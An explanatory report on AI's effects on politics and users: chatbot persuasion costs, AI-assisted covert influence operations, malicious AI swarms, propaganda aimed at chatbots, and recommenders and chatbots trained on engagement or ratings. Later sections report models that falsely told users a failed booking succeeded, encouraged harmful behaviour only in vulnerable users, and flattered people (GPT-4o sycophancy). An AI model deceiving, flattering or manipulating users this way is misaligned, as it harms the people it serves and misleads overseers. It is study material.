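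All of these figures are shares of conversations, and a small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. Suppose each user has 100 conversations in the months before an election, and 0.5% of all conversations are about voting. That could mean half of users ask about it once, or one user in 100 asks 50 times. The published figures don't show which is closer. They also cover only Claude, whose users may differ from those of larger chatbots. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

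### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign that does not own a popular chatbot has to pay to bring voters to one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this would cost. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately, an effect that had fallen to about 5 points five weeks later.

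The researchers took 5 points as the lasting effect of a conversation and recruited people to chat in three ways: with advertisements on Meta's platforms, with similar advertisements that offered $1, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They then calculated:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ effect per person reached

For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading voters with YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain. The median answer was 14%. Because campaigns often have minimal effects in the field and experts tend to be overconfident, the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisements, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect.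 The last column below shows the result of applying 14% to both.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Published cost per persuaded voter | Cost if both keep 14% of the survey effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

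Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements lose almost all their effect outside the survey. If advertisements keep 14% of their effect, they cost far less per voter even if chatbots keep all of theirs. The 14% figure may be too low for chatbots, since someone who chooses to have a conversation is probably paying attention. Chatbots have also improved since these experiments. In the 2026 comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le, they moved opinion on the same college-fees question about 50% more than a campaign video did, which would cut their relative cost by about a third but not close the gap in the last column.

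Finding enough willing people is another constraint. Fewer than 1% of those who saw the advertisement offering $1 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If each conversation shifted votes by an average of 5 percentage points, the total would be about 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than existing campaign methods, but that this could change as more people use chatbots.

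### Suspicion of bias and of AI outreach

People may also resist a chatbot they think is partisan. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. Politicians could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive by accusing it of bias, even when it is correcting a falsehood.

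Knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to matter less. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that identified itself as an AI.

For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had approached them about an issue they cared about. On seven-point scales, people rated contact by an AI as less acceptable than contact by a human, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point worse, but they were just as willing to take part. Nobody in the study had a conversation, so it does not show whether their disapproval would have made the AI less persuasive. The results suggest that a campaign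 using AI would lose some goodwill without losing much of its audience. A campaign that hides its sponsor, as state influence operations often do, can avoid that loss until somebody exposes it.

### Opposing campaigns and close elections

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, thinks AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that deeply held political views are hard to change, that persuasive messages must compete for scarce attention, and that people discount information from sources they distrust. The evidence for scarce attention is strong, since even a chatbot that people used every week had few chances to raise its subject. The claim that deeply held views are hard to change is weaker, because open conversations often change the minds of people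 who start out opposed.

Another sceptical argument is that opposing campaigns cancel each other out. If both sides use chatbots, then:

net shift = (A's reach × A's effect) − (B's reach × B's effect)

Suppose sides A and B each reach 10% of voters and move them 5 points in their own direction on a 100-point scale of opinion. The net shift is zero, and it stays zero if better technology doubles both effects. If B reaches only 6% of voters, average opinion moves 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points towards A. The contest may do harm even when the shifts cancel. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a possible arms race in which each side searches for facts that support it and invents them when it can't find any.

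The two sides' effects cancel out only if they have similar tools and audiences. If each side reached 10% of voters and only one had the newer GPT-4o, with its 3.5-point advantage in the British experiments, that side would gain 0.35 points. Access to persuasive models may not stay unequal for long, because campaigns can train small open models themselves, but access to an audience is harder to equalise. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* states that the company bans political advertising on its platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages. If OpenAI enforces these rules evenly, they restrict both sides, but they don't prevent a chatbot's owner from changing its instructions to favour one side. Opponents can't easily answer an argument if they don't know that millions of people are hearing it. Independent researchers could detect such a change by regularly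 asking the chatbot the same questions, as Velez and colleagues suggest.

Small effects could still decide a close election. Suppose a quarter of voters use one company's chatbot, half of those users oppose the candidate it favours, and hidden persuasion makes 1% of these opponents switch. That is 0.125% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.25 percentage points, or 12,500 votes in an election with 5 million voters. The 1% figure comes from the experiment on basic income, where the confidence interval included zero and effects more than three times as large. That figure may be too high for a presidential race, in which most people have already made up their minds.

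The case for concern is stronger in contests that few people follow. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures. People may therefore ask for advice more often in contests where they have weaker opinions and opposing campaigns have less money to reply. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of voters in a local contest ask a chatbot about it, and the answer leads one in five of them to switch to the same candidate. Then 1% of the votes change sides and the margin shifts by two points.

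Such a shift can happen without anyone planning it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who faced a ballot with 61 candidates for governor and asked Claude which best matched his values. Voters told the newspaper that this kind of research made them more confident in their choices. But chatbots probably favour candidates who are more prominent in the local press and on social media, because those candidates' views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed this, and some now publish more of their material as bullet points because they think chatbots favour that format.

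## Covert influence campaigns that use AI

A chatbot can persuade only the people who talk to it. A campaign can reach others by using AI to write posts, comments and articles, then publishing them under false names in places people already read. This is one kind of influence operation, a coordinated campaign to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it.

Suppose a mining company opposes a new law on water pollution. If it secretly pays for two hundred accounts that pose as local residents and attack the law together, it is running an influence operation. The accounts' posts could all be true, because the deception concerns who is speaking and how many people agree. If the company instead buys advertisements under its own name, it is campaigning openly, even if the advertisements mislead. A miner who believes a false rumour about job losses and shares it is spreading misinformation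 in good faith. A spammer who posts the same rumour to earn money from clicks may hide their identity but doesn't care what readers think of the law.

Techniques alone don't identify an influence operation, because the same ones can be used to advertise businesses. In Kenya, one person had Anthropic's Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts that looked like spontaneous praise for the energy minister, and used the same method to promote shops. The case is one of nine influence operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

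### What AI changes

Older networks of fake accounts needed many workers, and their repetitive posts helped researchers detect the networks, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). AI reduces the labour required. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, LKM Company, which had used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that fabricated news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image-generator prompts.

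Operators also use AI to hide their nationality. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, and told ChatGPT to remove signs that Russian speakers had written their posts. Such signs were easier to detect on the institute's website, which ChatGPT did not write. It called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The institute has disputed press reports of OpenAI's findings, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

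False identities have also become more convincing. Anthropic describes an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK, in which Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and chatted with his contacts from a cloned account. The operators shared an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Its memory files held banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so the agent could keep working without a person directing each session.

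Much of the AI use in these operations was office work. Operators had chatbots write progress reports for their bosses, draft employment contracts and score staff.

### How far operations spread

The number of posts, accounts or even views is weak evidence of whether an operation changed anything. A Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia ran about a thousand fake accounts, and its software let users choose how many artificial views to give a target. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only way to assess influence is to compare people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation.

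Investigators can rarely make that comparison while an operation is running, so they measure its spread instead. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed six categories for doing this, which many investigators now use.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stayed in one community on one platform | Posts praising Kenya's energy minister |
| Two | It reached new communities on one platform, or used several platforms but did not spread beyond its starting communities | LKM's fake news sites |
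| Three | It reached several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute |
| Four | Mainstream media carried it | An Iranian campaign about the war with the United States |
| Five | A politician or celebrity amplified it | A Russian campaign in Latin America |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails |

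The email leak did not involve AI. Russian military intelligence stole the messages, and their release led the party's chair to resign.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes the Iranian and Russian campaigns. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five operations and rated none above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

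The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader called Mia Clark. The centre's local employees wrote much of its material and apparently did not know that they worked for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia, they released a recording of a supposed water company employee who said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it (CyberScoop, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026).

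The campaign's top rating came from a less direct success. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators told their superiors they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. These reactions amplified the campaign, but they depended on an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, and impersonating an education authority does not require AI.

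The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to get into legitimate outlets a few years ago. His comparison is the clearest sign in either case that AI improved the result. But some of the articles appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post, and the operators' social media comments drew little attention.

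The higher ratings aren't evidence that AI has made propaganda more persuasive. OpenAI found that planting stories in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did, and that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI. Eight of Anthropic's nine cases have ratings, from One to Four. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came through state radio and television.

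These ratings have two weaknesses. They cover only the operations that AI companies catch, and the companies may ban the operators before a campaign has had time to find an audience. Operators who use open models on their own computers may go undetected. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale is also less suited to operations that don't seek a large audience. In a case that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an operator used Claude to write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. Such an operation could succeed by influencing a few diplomats.

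Operators' claims about their own success are unreliable. The Russians in Latin America claimed credit for events they had not caused. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, suggests on a Lawfare podcast that collective fear of influence operations helps sustain the contractors who run them. According to Lawfare, leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that builds psychological profiles and durable false personas. The documents are evidence of what the company built or hoped to sell, but they don't establish that it changed anyone's mind.

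### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

The best evidence on the effect of a real influence operation predates generative AI. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake American accounts before the 2016 presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines.

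At least 32 million American users may have been exposed to posts from the Russian accounts, but 1% of the people in the study accounted for 70% of exposures. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, were exposed to about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the election campaign, the average participant had about four posts a day from the Russian accounts in their timeline, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting.

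The study was observational, and "exposure" meant only that a post appeared in someone's timeline. It also could not rule out a very small effect. Trump won the three decisive states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, and a shift of that size would be far too small for this survey to detect. However, an operation that mostly reached committed supporters was unlikely to produce even that shift.

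According to Nimmo, the same organisation achieved "policy impact" in late 2016. This is Category Six, the highest level of spread. An operation can therefore reach Category Six even if nobody can find an effect on the people who saw its posts. The hacked emails also forced out a party official, which did not require any voter to change sides.

AI could remove some of the limits of the 2016 campaign, such as the cost of writing different posts for many communities. AI alone would not solve the problems of reaching undecided people and competing with the much larger volume of ordinary political news.

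### Romania and other elections since 2024

In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Declassified intelligence documents described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote. They also described large payments to people who promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI.

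The declassified documents gave good reason to think that somebody had organised and secretly paid for part of Georgescu's support, but they did not prove who was ultimately responsible. Romanian journalists reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping him, while prosecutors said in 2025 that Russia had run an online campaign to influence the vote. The documents did not estimate how many votes the accounts had changed, and they gave little indication that AI had been essential.

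Even so, the court cancelled a national vote. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. Otherwise a government could use vague claims of manipulation to overturn a result it disliked, and a foreign state could discredit an election just by being caught interfering in it.

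Reviews of the 2024 elections found less disruption from AI than many people had predicted. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They found that half had no deceptive purpose, and judged that the deceptive ones would usually have been cheap to produce without AI. OpenAI reported that none of the election operations it had disrupted went viral, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*. Reviews like these depend on public or detected material, so they can miss what circulates in private messages.

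Operators have continued to target elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary vote in September 2025, a former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to help spread fabricated claims about the country's president. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain.

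### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that past failures are a poor guide to what comes next. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight. Such a swarm can also work across platforms. Their main argument has four steps:

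1. An operator can run thousands of these personas.
2. Platforms and users mistake them for independent people.
3. People who see them conclude that a view is widely held.
4. Some of those people then change their own opinions or conduct.

Suppose 200 residents discuss a proposed dam on a local forum, and 120 support it. An operator adds 100 personas who oppose it. Then 180 of 300 participants, or 60%, appear to oppose the dam, although no resident has changed their mind. Residents who care what their neighbours think will respond to this apparent majority, even if the personas' arguments are no better.

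There is partial evidence for the first step. Operators have run a thousand fake accounts at once, given agents shared memories and automated the production of false news. In the cases Anthropic describes, however, people still chose the topics and talking points. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) presents swarms infiltrating African online communities as a plausible scenario, not as something researchers have observed.

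The evidence on detection is mixed. LKM's network became detectable on 11 September 2025 when it published almost identical articles within three minutes, a pattern that varied personas should prevent. Investigators can't count the networks they have failed to find, so they can't tell from their successes how often detection works.

Experiments support the idea that false signs of approval influence people. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such effect, because other users corrected them. Rating a comment is much less serious than choosing a government, though, and nobody has shown that a swarm changed political opinions in a real community.

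Schroeder and colleagues also worry that coordinated voices damage the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency for the average of many independent judgements to be accurate. The loss can be large. If n people's errors have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent people:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors in 1,000 people's judgements have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the crowd is only about as informative as 10 independent people. An AI swarm that slightly influenced everyone in the same direction could make a large crowd much less informative, and adding more people would barely help.

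A swarm of AI personas that mainly follow one another can't create a false majority, because few real people see their posts. Most of the networks that AI companies have exposed had this problem. A platform's ranking system could spread the posts to real people if it treated the personas' likes and replies as genuine engagement. Schroeder and colleagues call their claims conditional because a swarm's influence depends on its reach, and they acknowledge that people may respond by relying more on verified news or smaller communities. They suggest that platforms look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether posts are true, but genuine protest movements can also produce sudden bursts of similar posts.

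Harassment requires fewer steps than persuasion. A swarm of AI-run accounts that sends thousands of tailored insults to one journalist only has to get that journalist to read them. If the journalist leaves public life, the public loses that journalist's reporting.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

Some operators may be trying to influence chatbots rather than people. The Pravda network's many websites republish pro-Russian articles in dozens of languages. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human readers, so Schroeder and colleagues concluded that they are aimed mainly at the software that collects text for AI models. The articles could enter a model's training data and influence its answers long afterwards, or a chatbot could find them when it searches the web to answer a question.

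NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in 2025 with 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. But some of the prompts assumed a claim was true or asked for help spreading it, so the figure does not estimate how often an ordinary user would receive propaganda.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates. In their tests, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mainly when a question was about an obscure claim that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore attributed the results to gaps in the available information, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models more generally.

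If the gap explanation is right, broad contamination of chatbots is less likely, but the network can still do harm. An operator can create a gap by inventing an event, since no reputable article about it will exist until someone investigates. In the first hours, a search may find almost nothing except Pravda sites. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that chatbots occasionally link directly to sites run by foreign information operations. If gaps are the main cause, chatbots could reduce the problem by declining to answer from a single unknown source, and news organisations could help by publishing corrections quickly. These measures would help more than removing propaganda from training data.

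### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Political groups also used AI openly in advertising for the 2026 US midterm elections. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, repeated "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this about the government shutdown in a print interview, so there was no footage of it. The video carried the committee's name and a small label disclosing the use of AI.

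The video could still mislead someone who missed the label into thinking they had seen Schumer speak. But it was not an influence operation, because viewers knew who wanted to persuade them. They could discount it as a Republican attack, and journalists could question the committee.

Open campaigns can reach far more people than covert ones. In the 2016 Twitter study, politicians' posts outnumbered those of the Russian accounts by nine to one, and parties can also buy attention that a covert network has to earn or fake. A misleading advertisement from a major party may therefore affect more voters than a sophisticated foreign operation. Disclosure rules can address such advertisements directly because their sponsors are known, but investigators must first find the sponsor of a covert campaign.

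## Systems that learn to please or change their users

A recommender system or chatbot could change its users without anyone at the company intending it, if its training rewards reactions that are easier to get once users have changed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about recommender systems in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) summarises his argument that a system predicts users' behaviour better if it makes them more predictable. Russell thought this could push people towards political extremes, because people with extreme views are more consistent in what they click on.

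### Why a recommender might change its users' tastes

Suppose a video app offers Ana one video today and one tomorrow. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening video and a 30% chance of clicking on one about share trading. But seeing a trading video today would give her a taste for them, and tomorrow she would have an 80% chance of clicking on another. (These numbers are invented.)

| Videos offered | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her tastes had stayed the same |
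|---|---|---|
| Gardening, then gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trading, then trading | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

A system trained to maximise only the next click offers Ana gardening today, while one trained to maximise clicks over both days offers her trading, which gets 0.2 fewer clicks on average today but 0.3 more tomorrow. The second system only has to learn from many users that this sequence gets more clicks. It needs no instruction to change Ana and no concept of her tastes.

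Changing Ana's tastes doesn't obviously harm her, since a good teacher also gives pupils new tastes. But a teacher usually has a view on whether the new taste is worth having, while the system counts a click on a trading video the same as a click on a gardening video.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn the most reward. YouTube and Meta have used this method to improve their recommendations. The simulated users started with similar tastes and gradually adopted tastes that the feed was likely to satisfy. Users with particular tastes chose less randomly, so the system could earn more engagement from them.

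| Training | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes | Value by the tastes users would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement than the short-term one by moving users towards predictable tastes. What it gave them had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-term system also shifted tastes, though less, so training only for the next click doesn't remove the problem. The penalty worked, but it cut the long-term system's engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept.

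In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a political feed. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The researchers assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more partisan. With a left-wing user, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's preferences. It then recommended mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan, and spent the second half recommending left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because it could not polarise them in this simulation.

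The polarising strategy earned similar rewards to a simple rule that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had done best. Training nevertheless produced the polarising strategy repeatedly, so a company could end up with a polarising system even if a harmless one would have been about as profitable.

Both simulations show that the incentive can exist and that a system can learn to act on it. But the researchers built the effect on users into the simulations, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which the system would act on the incentive. The assumption about opposing posts may also be wrong for most people. When researchers reduced like-minded posts in Facebook users' feeds in 2020, the users' political attitudes did not measurably change.

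There is almost no direct evidence that deployed platforms shift people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The talk *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, 2023) still left open whether real systems act on the incentive. In the experiment on X, ranking changed some users' opinions and the accounts they followed, but this could be a side effect of promoting popular posts. YouTube's recommendations led automated accounts to less partisan videos than real people chose, the opposite of what Russell's argument would predict.

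A platform could test the idea by randomly assigning users to recommenders trained for short-term or long-term engagement, then comparing how their tastes changed over several months. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but they can't retrain the platform's system.

### How training on ratings produces flattery

The evidence is better for a similar problem in chatbots called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings of its replies.

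Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to put their savings into opening a café. A reply that explains the risks gets a thumbs-up from 60% of them, and a reply that praises the plan gets one from 70%. Training on these ratings makes the chatbot more likely to praise such plans, even if most of the cafés later fail, because people rate the advice before they find out whether it was good.

Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached users on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

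The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

The company's tests also failed to stop the release. A small group of users liked the new model and it did well in automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That feedback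 improved while the product got worse, as can happen with engagement on a feed.

This case is fairly strong evidence that ordinary commercial development can accidentally produce a sycophantic chatbot. It is weaker evidence that such accidents last, since the company noticed within days. But the flattery was extreme enough to be obvious, and a milder version might have remained in use.

### Models that manipulated only some users

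A chatbot could also flatter or mislead only the people who respond well to such treatment. To test this, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). At first, the models almost always behaved acceptably.

In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported the failure, so it learned to tell them falsely that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rated it highly if it encouraged them to give in. The researchers varied the share of users who were open to manipulation in this way. Even when only 2% were, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their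 harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations will include about two of theirs. The models trained with 2% vulnerable users did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Yet 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 24 million people.

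The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

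The experiments involved no real people, and another language model supplied most of the ratings. They therefore show that the training method can produce targeted manipulation, but not how many real users would reward it. Companies also use other training signals and safety checks that could reduce the effect. The result matters most for companies that train directly on their own users' ratings, because a model usually has no information about a paid rater but may have a lot about a user.

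### What flattering advice does to quarrels

A chatbot's sycophancy can affect people who never use it. If the chatbot tells a user they were right to shout at their sister, some of the harm falls on the sister. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, call this a third-party harm, and in economic terms it is an externality.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often chatbots side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case. On average, 11 AI models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

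The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict, along with an AI reply that was either flattering or more critical. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own past with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of flattering advice, compared with non-flattering advice | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
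| Belief that they (or the person in the story) were right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

In people's own conflicts, willingness to make peace fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This may be partly because the flattering chatbot said less about the other person and their point of view. Participants rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on those reactions would therefore choose the version that made people less willing to make peace.

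The experiments compare flattering AI advice with more critical AI advice, so they don't show whether someone who asks a chatbot will be less willing to apologise than someone who asks a loyal friend, who might also take their side. The researchers measured intentions after one conversation and didn't check who later apologised. They also chose conflicts with fairly low stakes, and the Reddit votes probably reflect American ideas of good behaviour.

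Even so, this is the best evidence that sycophancy could have effects beyond the user. The total effect depends on how often people ask for such advice. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, although ChatGPT has so many users that this is still a very large number.

### Companionship, loneliness and dependence

Some people use chatbots for company as well as advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Digital Wellness Lab, 2026) reports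 that 46% of boys and 33% of girls in a separate survey of American teenagers saw chatbots as a potential friend.

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers say this correlation doesn't show what causes what. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so there is little sign that chatbots have replaced friends for most young people.

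*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, run by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but this is only a correlation because participants chose how much to use it. The trial also can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot, because every participant had one.

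Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested that directly. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one. They also blocked more than thirty assistants on the participants' computers. The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased how often people met others in person by 0.18 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on their emotional state, their broader well-being or the time they spent working.

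Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Attachment to the chatbot is therefore unlikely to explain the result. When asked how their social lives had changed, some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the AI. If that is the main reason, even a perfectly honest chatbot could make people slightly lonelier, and the people they stopped asking would lose some company too.

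The effect on loneliness is small, and participants knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. They volunteered to give it up for $40 a week, so the study probably missed the people most attached to AI. Two weeks after the break, loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower than in the comparison group, but only 442 people answered that survey.

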